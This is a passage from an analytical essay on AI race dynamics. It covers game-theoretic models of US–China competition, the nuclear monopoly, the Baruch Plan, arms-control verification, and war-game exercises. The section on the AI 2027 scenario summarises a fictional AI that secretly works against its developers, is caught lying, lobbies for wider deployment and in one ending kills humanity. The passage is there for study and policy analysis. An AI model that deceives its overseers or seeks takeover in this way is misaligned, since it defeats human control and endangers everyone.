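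A country that accelerates while its rival does not gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of winning, and loses *c*. Everything depends on which is larger. Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so that the gain is 2. If *c* is only 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma (the state's payoff comes first in each cell):

| Prisoner's dilemma (*c* = 1) | Rival keeps baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
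|---|---|---|
| State keeps baseline pace | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| State accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The state gets a higher payoff by accelerating, whether its rival holds back (7 instead of 6) or accelerates (5 instead of 3). The same is true of the rival, so both accelerate and receive 5, although each would receive 6 if they both held back. A promise to hold back would not help, because each would gain by breaking it.

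If the two governments come to believe that the cost of catastrophe is 3, they are in a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt or a coordination game:

| Trust dilemma (*c* = 3) | Rival keeps baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps baseline pace | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| State accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

The state now prefers to hold back if its rival does, since 6 beats 5, but still prefers to accelerate if its rival accelerates, since 3 beats 1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and each country needs a reason to expect restraint from the other before it will hold back. Katzke and Futerman reached a similar conclusion by informal argument.

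Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the numbers in their payoff tables beyond their order. The order is enough to identify which game the countries are playing, but how much trust they need depends on the sizes of the payoffs. With the payoffs above, a state should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. In general, the chance has to exceed the gain from accelerating alone divided by *c*. If *c* were 20, a 10 per cent chance would be enough, so governments that feared catastrophe more would need less trust to hold back.

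Both governments have to share that fear, however, because the less worried one determines the outcome for both. Suppose Washington puts the cost at 3 and Beijing puts it at 1. Beijing will accelerate whatever Washington does. If Washington understands this, it will accelerate too, since by its own estimate it gets 3 by accelerating and 1 by holding back.

An essay posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out how likely a catastrophe has to be before the game changes. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get zero. If a state builds it alone, it loses control with probability *p* and otherwise gets the benefit of winning. Building alone stops being attractive when the expected loss outweighs the expected benefit:

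*p* > benefit of winning / (benefit of winning + harm from catastrophe)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, *p* only has to exceed 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, *p* only has to exceed 1 per cent. The essay is a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who thought that deterrence would fail unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". That would be correct only if catastrophe were no worse than winning is good.

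The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose, so the essay concludes that fear of losing can never turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. That is true, but fear of losing does make trust harder. Suppose there is a 20 per cent risk of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. If losing is five times as bad, the figure rises to 71 per cent.

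The trust dilemma also depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that the full loss applies as soon as one country accelerates, so a second country adds no danger by joining in, though they acknowledge that two racers might create more risk than one. In the example above, if the second racer added a further loss of more than 2, a state would do better to keep its baseline pace even while its rival raced.

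### A frontrunner and a laggard

The countries in these tables are equals, but the proposal that the United States should win assumes that it is ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states of unequal strength that each choose to race or to pause. Their game has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard in computing power, research and wealth combined. It starts at 0, which is parity.
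- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, measures how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be larger than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can overcome the gap.

A state that races has a safety level *s* of 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and both states lose *C* in a catastrophe.

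If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(*b*), where *b* = (1 − *s*)/σ. Roussel and colleagues then find the value of *C* at which each state would switch from racing to pausing. Let *Q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state pauses in response to a pause if

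*C* ≥ *W* × (1 − exp(−*b*)) × *Q*/(1 − *s*) − 1

and it pauses even against a rival that races if

*C* ≥ *sW* × (exp(*b*) − 1) × *Q*/(1 − *s*) − 1

The states end up in one of four "worlds", as Roussel and colleagues call them, depending on the value of *C*. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears a catastrophe. In Trust, each pauses if it can rely on the other to pause, and races otherwise. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because this is its chance to catch up.

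For a numerical case, let the winner take everything (*W* = 1), and set σ at 0.1 and the gap at 0.1. The frontrunner then wins 73 per cent of the time if both states make the same choice. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning jumps from 27 to 62 per cent. The laggard's threshold for answering a pause with a pause is

1 × (1 − 0.223) × 0.731/0.15 − 1 = 2.79

The frontrunner switches to pausing at a *C* of only 0.39, because its *Q* is 0.269 instead of 0.731. It has less to gain by racing, since it will probably win anyway. The table gives the values of *C* at which the states switch to pausing, for this gap and for one twice as large.

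| Switch from racing to pausing | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | 0.39 | Pauses at any cost |
| Frontrunner, even if the laggard races | 4.31 | 1.35 |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | 2.79 | 3.56 |
| Laggard, even if the frontrunner races | 13.42 | 16.38 |

With the smaller gap, if *C* is below 2.79, the laggard races whatever the frontrunner does, and the frontrunner races in response (Preemption). If *C* is between 2.79 and 4.31, the two states are in Trust. If *C* is above 4.31, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best response is to pause too (Safe Harmony).

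With the larger gap, Trust no longer occurs. Preemption now ends when *C* reaches 1.35, and the states are in Subversion when *C* is between 1.35 and 3.56. If *C* is 2, for example, the frontrunner pauses even though this cuts its chance of winning from 88 to 62 per cent. Pausing lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 6 per cent, because only a victory by the laggard can then cause one.

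Doubling the gap makes the frontrunner more willing to pause, as Aschenbrenner and Anthropic say a larger lead would. But it also makes the laggard less willing to pause, raising its threshold from 2.79 to 3.56. A leader that used its lead to slow down would then face a rival with more reason to keep going, and might also need some way to stop that rival.

These thresholds are low for anyone who equates catastrophe with extinction. In the earlier US–China example, *k* was the harm from losing control divided by the harm from Chinese domination. When the winner takes everything, *k* equals *C* + 1, so the laggard would agree to a mutual pause once it thought losing control was 3.79 times as bad as domination.

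The thresholds fall further if winning matters less or depends more on luck. With the smaller gap, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 cuts the laggard's threshold for a mutual pause from 2.79 to 1.65. Doubling σ to 0.2 cuts it to 1.19, because a burst of speed then adds less to a state's chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In their equations, however, one of the two states always wins, so a higher σ only makes the winner harder to predict.

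The model also generously assumes that when both states pause, one of them still wins and its superintelligence is certain to be safe. That is the payoff of a slow, careful race that ends well, whereas a long moratorium could leave both sides without the benefits. A pause also might not solve alignment. If it left a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe and racing still gave the same advantage in speed, the laggard's threshold would rise from 2.79 to about 4.4.

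Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful than they once thought. They cite experts' open letters from 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. These are signs of concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still think losing the race would be worse than a 15 per cent risk of disaster.

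### The suicide region

Unlike the models so far, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) examines a race in which neither state has any hope that its rival will stop. Tan starts from real options theory, which treats an investment as an option that a firm can use now or later. When the future is uncertain and a mistake would be costly, waiting is usually better. Tan asks how the value of waiting changes when the winner takes everything and a mistake by either side ruins both.

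Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of the investment, *D* the cost of ruin, and π the probability that the system is aligned. The state that deploys first is the leader, and its rival is the follower:

Leader's payoff = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower's payoff = −(1 − π)*D*

The follower suffers the ruin just as the leader does, so the term for ruin cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* may be.

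Suppose that *I* is 1, π is 0.5 and *D* is 10. A state will deploy if AGI is worth more than 2, but it can expect to gain only if AGI is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the suicide region, where a rational state deploys a system that it expects to leave it worse off than if nobody deployed one. If *D* rises to 100, the region extends from 2 to 102, because the greater danger does not change the value above which the state deploys.

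A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it gives its own system a 50 per cent chance of being aligned and its rival's a 40 per cent chance, deploying first reduces the expected loss from ruin by 1. Tan calls this reduction a saviour premium. In this example the premium offsets the whole investment, so the state would be willing to deploy an AGI worth almost nothing. Both sides can reason this way, and each may sincerely believe that it is the careful one.

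These results conflict with those of Abraham and colleagues, who find that cooperation is stable if a catastrophe would be harmful enough. Tan explains that they model the choice before a race, while he models a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. He compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy, and leaves out the case in which both wait. The cancellation therefore shows that a treaty would achieve little if it only informed states of how great the danger was, but it leaves open whether they would respond to a shared danger if they had a credible way to stop together.

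It also matters who suffers when something goes wrong. In an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety procedures move faster and save money, but they alone bear the risk, which can restrain them. Under Tan's assumptions, careful developers suffer the disaster too, so a developer gains nothing by being careful alone.

Tan considers two ways to close the suicide region. A regulator could require the leader to post a deposit, which the leader would forfeit if it deployed a system without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be 2*D* to match the danger to both countries, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe. Alternatively, the winner could promise the loser a share of the prize. This share would have to be about 45 per cent in the example with *D* = 10. That is a lot for a winner to give up, and the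 loser would have to believe that the winner would hand it over.

### Races that unfold over time

A real race lasts for years, and each side can respond to what the other does. Abraham and colleagues extend their game to many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive and the countries also benefit from ordinary AI. A country that accelerates in one round may lose the benefits of cooperation in later ones, because its rival can retaliate. This threat can sustain cooperation even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that both countries also do better before AGI arrives if both hold back than if both race. But the threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to retaliate. An agreement that looked stable ten years before AGI might fail in the last few months. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root,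 2026), another RAND paper, finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a dangerous technology. They suggest the model may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm profits from being ahead, but a disaster would end both firms' profits. If each can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which further progress adds more risk than profit. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will see this and stop too.

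If the news travels slowly, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival carries on and the risk keeps growing. Racing forever can then be an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. A firm may also suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, both firms race to disaster even if neither is a fanatic. Better monitoring usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

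This is consistent with the curse of too much information because the two models concern different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and so how close the race is, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn whether a rival has stopped, which allows them to stop together. A report that a rival had halted its training runs would therefore help in a way that a report of its test scores might not. In practice, though, it would be hard to verify the halt without also learning something about the scores.

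In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow firms to slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that research. The two firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping capabilities close to what safety research can handle. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both are at intermediate levels, and only pacing is when the risk is high.

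A simple case shows how much risk it takes for pacing to pay. Suppose that safety research advances at 60 per cent of the maximum speed of AI development, and that when both firms develop at full speed their profits grow by 10 per cent a year. Two firms that are level with each other, and no further ahead than safety research allows, then do better by pacing together than by racing together if racing would bring an effective risk of disaster of at least 4 per cent a year:

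(1 − 0.6) × 0.10 = 0.04

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy resembles the plan to spend a lead on safety research. The leader builds a lead of a chosen size, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower keeps racing. They find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most capable systems before deploying them, because a firm could then build a large lead before its rival knew it had broken the agreement. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, but firms may still race even if safety research nearly keeps up with full-speed development.

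### What the models leave out

Almost all of these models treat a country as one rational player, but a government is made up of people with their own interests. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president's party has an election to win every four years, and may prefer a quick success to a safer policy whose benefits come later. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as his only chance to escape death, in which case he would value winning far more than his country did.

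Most of the models also have only two players. A third could upset an agreement between the other two, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. In their model, the race ends when one state succeeds. If the loser could keep working on its own system, a safe win would remain safe only as long as the winner could prevent the loser from building a misaligned one.

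The risk figure has a large effect on the results, and nobody has measured it. In the example with the smaller gap, lowering the risk from 15 to 5 per cent raises the laggard's threshold for a mutual pause from 2.79 to 4.75. It also changes part of the range from Trust to Subversion, so a diplomat would face a different problem. The same figure determines how much speed a state gains by racing, because the model converts each unit of safety directly into speed. But a government might find that some precautions take almost no time, while others take months and achieve little.

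The players also have few moves. In these games a state cannot steal its rival's model or bomb its data centres, although either action could decide a real race. The capability gap stays fixed and both sides know its size, whereas a real government would have to guess it.

The models also do not consider what the winner does with its power. Roussel and colleagues give a safe win a value of 1 whether the winning government still answers to its voters or has become a dictatorship. Suppose that citizens expect an even chance that their government would become a dictatorship if it won, and think this would be as bad as a safe victory by the rival. If the winner takes everything, a safe win is worth only 0.5 to them, and the level of harm from catastrophe at which they would want to pause falls by half. In the first example, the laggard's citizens would favour a mutual pause once that harm reached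 1.39, while a government that expected to keep power for itself would not favour one until it reached 2.79.

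## The nuclear monopoly and other historical cases

In most of these models the race ends when somebody wins, so they don't show how a real government behaves once it is ahead. The closest historical case is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from the first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. A democracy had set out to beat a dictatorship to a weapon that might decide a world war, and it succeeded.

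### The race with Germany

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the end of April 1939 Germany had a secret nuclear project in its war office. Several of the physicists who pressed the United States to build a bomb had fled Europe and feared that Hitler would get one first. The Manhattan Project grew out of that fear. At its peak it consumed about 0.4 per cent of American GDP, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022).

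Germany had dropped out of the race before the project reached that size. By the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, and they never went beyond research. The Soviet programme in 1943 had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. So for more than two years the United States was working at full speed with no serious competitor.

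The Allies did not know this, and Ord is surprised by how little they spied on a programme they feared so much. The main American search for evidence came only after D-Day, when agents raced ahead of the advancing troops to find out how far the Germans had got.

Ignorance is a good defence of starting the Manhattan Project but a weaker one of continuing it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined to deter Hitler. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarking over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left before Christmas that year, although in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) cautions that the story of his departure is more complicated than it seems. Few of his colleagues asked whether they should stop. Germany surrendered two months before the first test, and by then the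 government had other uses for the bomb.

In the late 1950s, American officials similarly came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour and hurried to build more missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. A capable government can believe for years that it is in a race when its rival isn't racing, and some critics suspect the United States is making this mistake about China now.

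### Soviet espionage

The Soviet Union found out about the bomb early. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's atomic research at about the time American scientists were first reading it. From the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall later passed on descriptions of the plutonium bomb, and the machinist David Greenglass described parts of its detonation system. One Soviet estimate put the stolen material at 10,000 typed pages in total. Ord reports that historians often credit the spies with speeding up the Soviet bomb by one or two years.

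Most of the spies acted from conviction, and the Soviet Union was then an American ally, so a project with fewer communist sympathisers might leak less. But even perfect security could not have hidden one of the most useful facts, that a bomb was possible. The bombing of Hiroshima proved it, and Stalin expanded his programme at once.

The American lead then shrank from four years for the fission bomb to one year for the intercontinental missile. For the hydrogen bomb it was one year or three, depending on whether one counts a 1953 Soviet test that got most of its power from fission. Ord concludes that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals within about two months to two years. He therefore argues that AI developers cannot leave safety research until just before they reach general intelligence, because they would have almost no lead in which to do it.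 This is a direct objection to any plan to move quickly and pause late.

### Why the United States did not attack

The United States could have used force to remain the only nuclear power. Soon after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that it use its temporary superiority to impose disarmament on every country outside a close American alliance. If "one or two wars were necessary", he wrote, they would be brief. Convergence Analysis, a research group, treats this as an early example of a plan to make the world safe through one country's monopoly. Russell's proposal closely resembles Aschenbrenner's. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, also favoured using force. Albert Einstein rejected the idea, arguing that even the easiest victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and the United States policing the Soviet Union for generations.

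The US government did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) attributes this to both restraint and weakness. The public was tired of war, and some officials thought starting one would betray American principles. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners had little idea where to aim them. The Soviet army would probably have responded to an attack by occupying much of Europe.

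American officials also thought they had plenty of time. Groves compared the contest between Soviet and American industry to a race between an oxcart and an automobile, and one war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. But two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Public support for a preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the monopoly was already over.

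Advocates of an American victory in AI can fairly point out that a democracy once held a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon and did not use it for conquest. However, the kind of superintelligence Aschenbrenner expects would find the targets and disarm the enemy with few losses to its owner. That would remove the practical obstacles to an attack and leave only the moral and political ones. The history of the 1940s doesn't show whether those alone would have been enough to prevent an attack.

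### How little the monopoly achieved

Some American officials called the bomb "the winning weapon", but it settled few disputes in their favor. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, was a hawk at first, but he came to support international control in late 1945 after finding that the bomb didn't help in his talks with the Soviets. Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded by flying in food and coal. AI Frontiers credits the bomb with giving the country unparalleled international influence, and it may well have discouraged an attack on Western Europe, but that influence fell far short of the power to dictate terms.

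The American record on the five conditions for a safe win is mixed, and one of them, alignment, has no counterpart in the nuclear case. The United States built the bomb four years before any other country, and no war between great powers broke out during its monopoly. Elected leaders stayed in charge, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission. Secrecy had somewhat strained legitimacy, since few members of Congress had known what they were funding and Truman learned the details only after he became president. Control was a clearer failure, because the bomb designs leaked even though the state kept the bombs themselves.

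Success on most of these points did not produce lasting safety. The four-year American monopoly was long enough to negotiate a settlement, and the United States did propose one. But nuclear arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

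Aschenbrenner wants the leader in AI to offer its rival a deal from a position of strength, and the United States did roughly that in 1946. In March a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a plan drafted largely by consultants under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants thought inspecting national programmes would never be enough, so they wanted a United Nations agency to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous facility. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement broke down.

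Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, partly because Congress liked him, and Baruch made it tougher. His version began with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep making bombs until the final stage, when it would hand them over. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium supplies, and that Baruch wanted them to reveal both before the United States decided whether to go ahead. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. It would have banned atomic weapons and destroyed the existing ones within three months, leaving each country to punish violations under its own laws. Under either plan, the side that moved first would have been exposed if the other then backed out.

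Inspection raised a similar difficulty. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where the Soviet facilities were, information that American bomber planners lacked. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied one side without seeming to threaten the survival of the other. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection, according to documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. A scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. But the inspectors were to work within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

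Baruch fought hardest over that veto, insisting that no state should be able to use it to escape punishment. This was probably the least important of the disputes, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a Security Council vote would hardly affect that decision. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for his plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan from going further.

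Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet counterproposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore call the failure overdetermined, though they warn that it is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

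Researchers have since drawn lessons about AI from the episode. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history in this way. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that no rival will regard such a proposal as fair. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they think became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other.

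Stalin's refusal is some evidence against Anthropic's claim that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. It is weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner's view that the United States should wait until it is clearly going to win before negotiating. Stalin correctly thought he could catch up. A rival that knew it could not catch up might accept terms that he refused, if it did not attack first.

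### Three later agreements

Later negotiators set more modest goals and got better results. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and two other agreements show how much each result depended on what the parties could verify.

| Agreement | What it restricted | How a rival could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space | Sensors outside the other country | Testing moved underground |
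| SALT I (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles, and missile defences | Satellite photographs | Both sides largely kept to the limits but added warheads |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons | No routine inspections | The Soviet Union secretly ran a vast programme |

The negotiators meant the test ban to cover every kind of test. But a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph, and telling them apart might require a visit to the site. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow no more than three, so the negotiators dropped underground tests from the treaty. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the signatories from developing new weapons. China did not sign and tested its first bomb in October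 1964.

SALT worked because missile silos are large and do not move. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's launchers from space, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites used for this. However, satellite images did not show how many warheads were inside a missile, and SALT I did not limit warheads. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, so their arsenals kept growing under the cap on launchers. A limit on AI data centres might have the same weakness if developers could keep improving the algorithms that run in them.

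Biological weapons are much harder to observe, because a plant that makes vaccines can also make anthrax. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people after the country had signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Many Soviet officials had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but the Soviets had no way to confirm it.

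*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a 2023 report, counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, so monitoring between enemies is well tested. But the test ban and SALT succeeded partly because negotiators chose limits that their instruments could check and left out some of the weapons that mattered most. These cases don't settle whether anyone could verify a limit on AI.

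The two nuclear agreements also suggest that rivals don't have to be equal to make a deal. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles by the time of SALT, but when the United States signed the test ban in 1963, it had several times as many warheads as the Soviets. By then each country could do the other terrible damage, which seems to have mattered more than equal numbers.

The biological case gives some support to Aschenbrenner's objection to a superintelligence treaty, because a great power cheated on an enormous scale and got away with it for years. That cheating did not overturn the balance of power, because the United States still had its nuclear deterrent, but a secret superintelligence project might.

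### Where the analogy fails

A bomb has no goals of its own. The nearest thing to the alignment problem at Los Alamos was the worry that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which the physicists could assess by calculation before they tested anything. Developers of superintelligence have no equivalent calculation. The nuclear case therefore makes a race look safer than it would be with AI, since the winner in 1945 could count on controlling its weapon. Convergence Analysis points out that this difference also gives states a reason for restraint that they did not have in 1945.

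The American government commissioned, funded and owned the bomb, but private firms are building AI for customers around the world. AI is also worth far more to the civilian economy than nuclear technology was in the 1940s. Limiting AI would affect some of the world's largest businesses, whereas the test ban did not take a popular product away from any company.

An AI model is also much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. About 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget went on separating one form of uranium from another. Soviet spies could steal designs, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own factories, and a shortage of uranium held its programme back until the Red Army captured German supplies. Someone who steals a finished AI model needs only enough computers to run it. A monopoly on superintelligence would probably be shorter than the four years the American nuclear monopoly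 lasted.

The end of that monopoly might also be hard to see. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the Soviet test, and even then some senior officials refused to believe the evidence. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that a country's first deployment of superintelligence is unlikely to produce any such signal. So the leader might keep planning around an advantage it had already lost.

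The strategic value of nuclear weapons also levels off, since a country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from another thousand warheads. This made it easier for both superpowers to accept a cap. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau in the strategic value of AI. If there is none, a state that agreed to stop at a certain level would give up advantages that might have kept growing.

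## Scenario exercises, strategy ratings and surveys

No government has ever raced to build something that might have goals of its own, so analysts have studied the question by writing scenarios, running war games, rating strategies against one another, and polling experts and the public. All these methods depend on people's judgement. They can reveal a path that planners had missed or show which assumption a conclusion depends on, but they can't provide the probabilities a government would want before deciding to race.

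### The two endings of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional race between an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, drawing on trends in computing power and performance, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI but thought it would probably arrive later, and they have since pushed some of their estimates back.

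In the story, OpenBrain is about six months ahead in the middle of 2026. China steals one of its models the following February, and by August the lead is down to two months, even though American companies have 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China has 10 per cent. But OpenBrain's AI systems have sped up its algorithmic research 25-fold, so a two-month lead amounts to about four years of progress at the ordinary rate.

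In September of the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's researchers find worrying but circumstantial evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to stop using the system, and its members stand to lose a good deal of power if they slow down. Most arguments about using a lead to work on safety assume that the leader will recognise when to stop. In this scenario, reasonable members of the committee disagree about whether that time has come, even though it has.

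In the ending that Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote first, OpenBrain continues developing its AI. The AI performs superbly on tests, so the government deploys it throughout the military and among policymakers, and the AI cites the race with China to argue for wider deployment. Once it has enough robots, it kills everyone with a biological weapon.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. They build a weaker system that has to reason in plain English, so that people can read its plans, and by January 2028 they have an aligned successor. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the first ending.

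That delay is twice as long as OpenBrain's two-month lead. DeepCent catches up by December, and OpenBrain pulls ahead again only because the president has used emergency powers to shut down the five trailing American AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain then has half of the world's computing power, five times as much as China has. Without this intervention, the lead would not have allowed enough time for the safety work.

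Much else has to go right. The researchers solve alignment in about three months. China considers going to war over the growing American advantage but doesn't. DeepCent's superintelligence turns out to be misaligned, but it is weaker than the American one and settles for a share of the resources in space. Some of the people in charge fantasise about seizing power, but none of them tries. All this goes right because Kokotajlo and colleagues were looking for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point, so the second ending isn't evidence that people probably would stay in control.

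It would also barely count as a safe win, because the committee controlling the superintelligence is unelected. When an opposition candidate demands that Congress take over, the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario as ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down is the better choice, but they do not recommend either branch as a plan. In their own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

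### War games

In a war game, people other than the author make the decisions, so the result depends less on one writer's idea of how governments behave. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which players act for the United States, China, or developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its published lessons come from facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. They found that races tended to destabilise the simulated world and that cybersecurity mattered a great deal. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to maintain, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game completely.

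These are patterns that facilitators noticed, not a count of how often racing ended in disaster. A count would be weak evidence anyway, because a game's designers decide how dangerous its AI systems are, and reckless players will lose more often if the designers make alignment hard.

RAND, an American research institute, has run a series of "Day After AGI" exercises. Girven reports 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios over about a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spending more than 1,400 player-hours on them. Each session lasts two hours, so sessions averaged about 13 players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that every scenario presents an acute security crisis that is also a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI. The players discuss what the crisis means for the United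 States, guided by someone playing the national security adviser.

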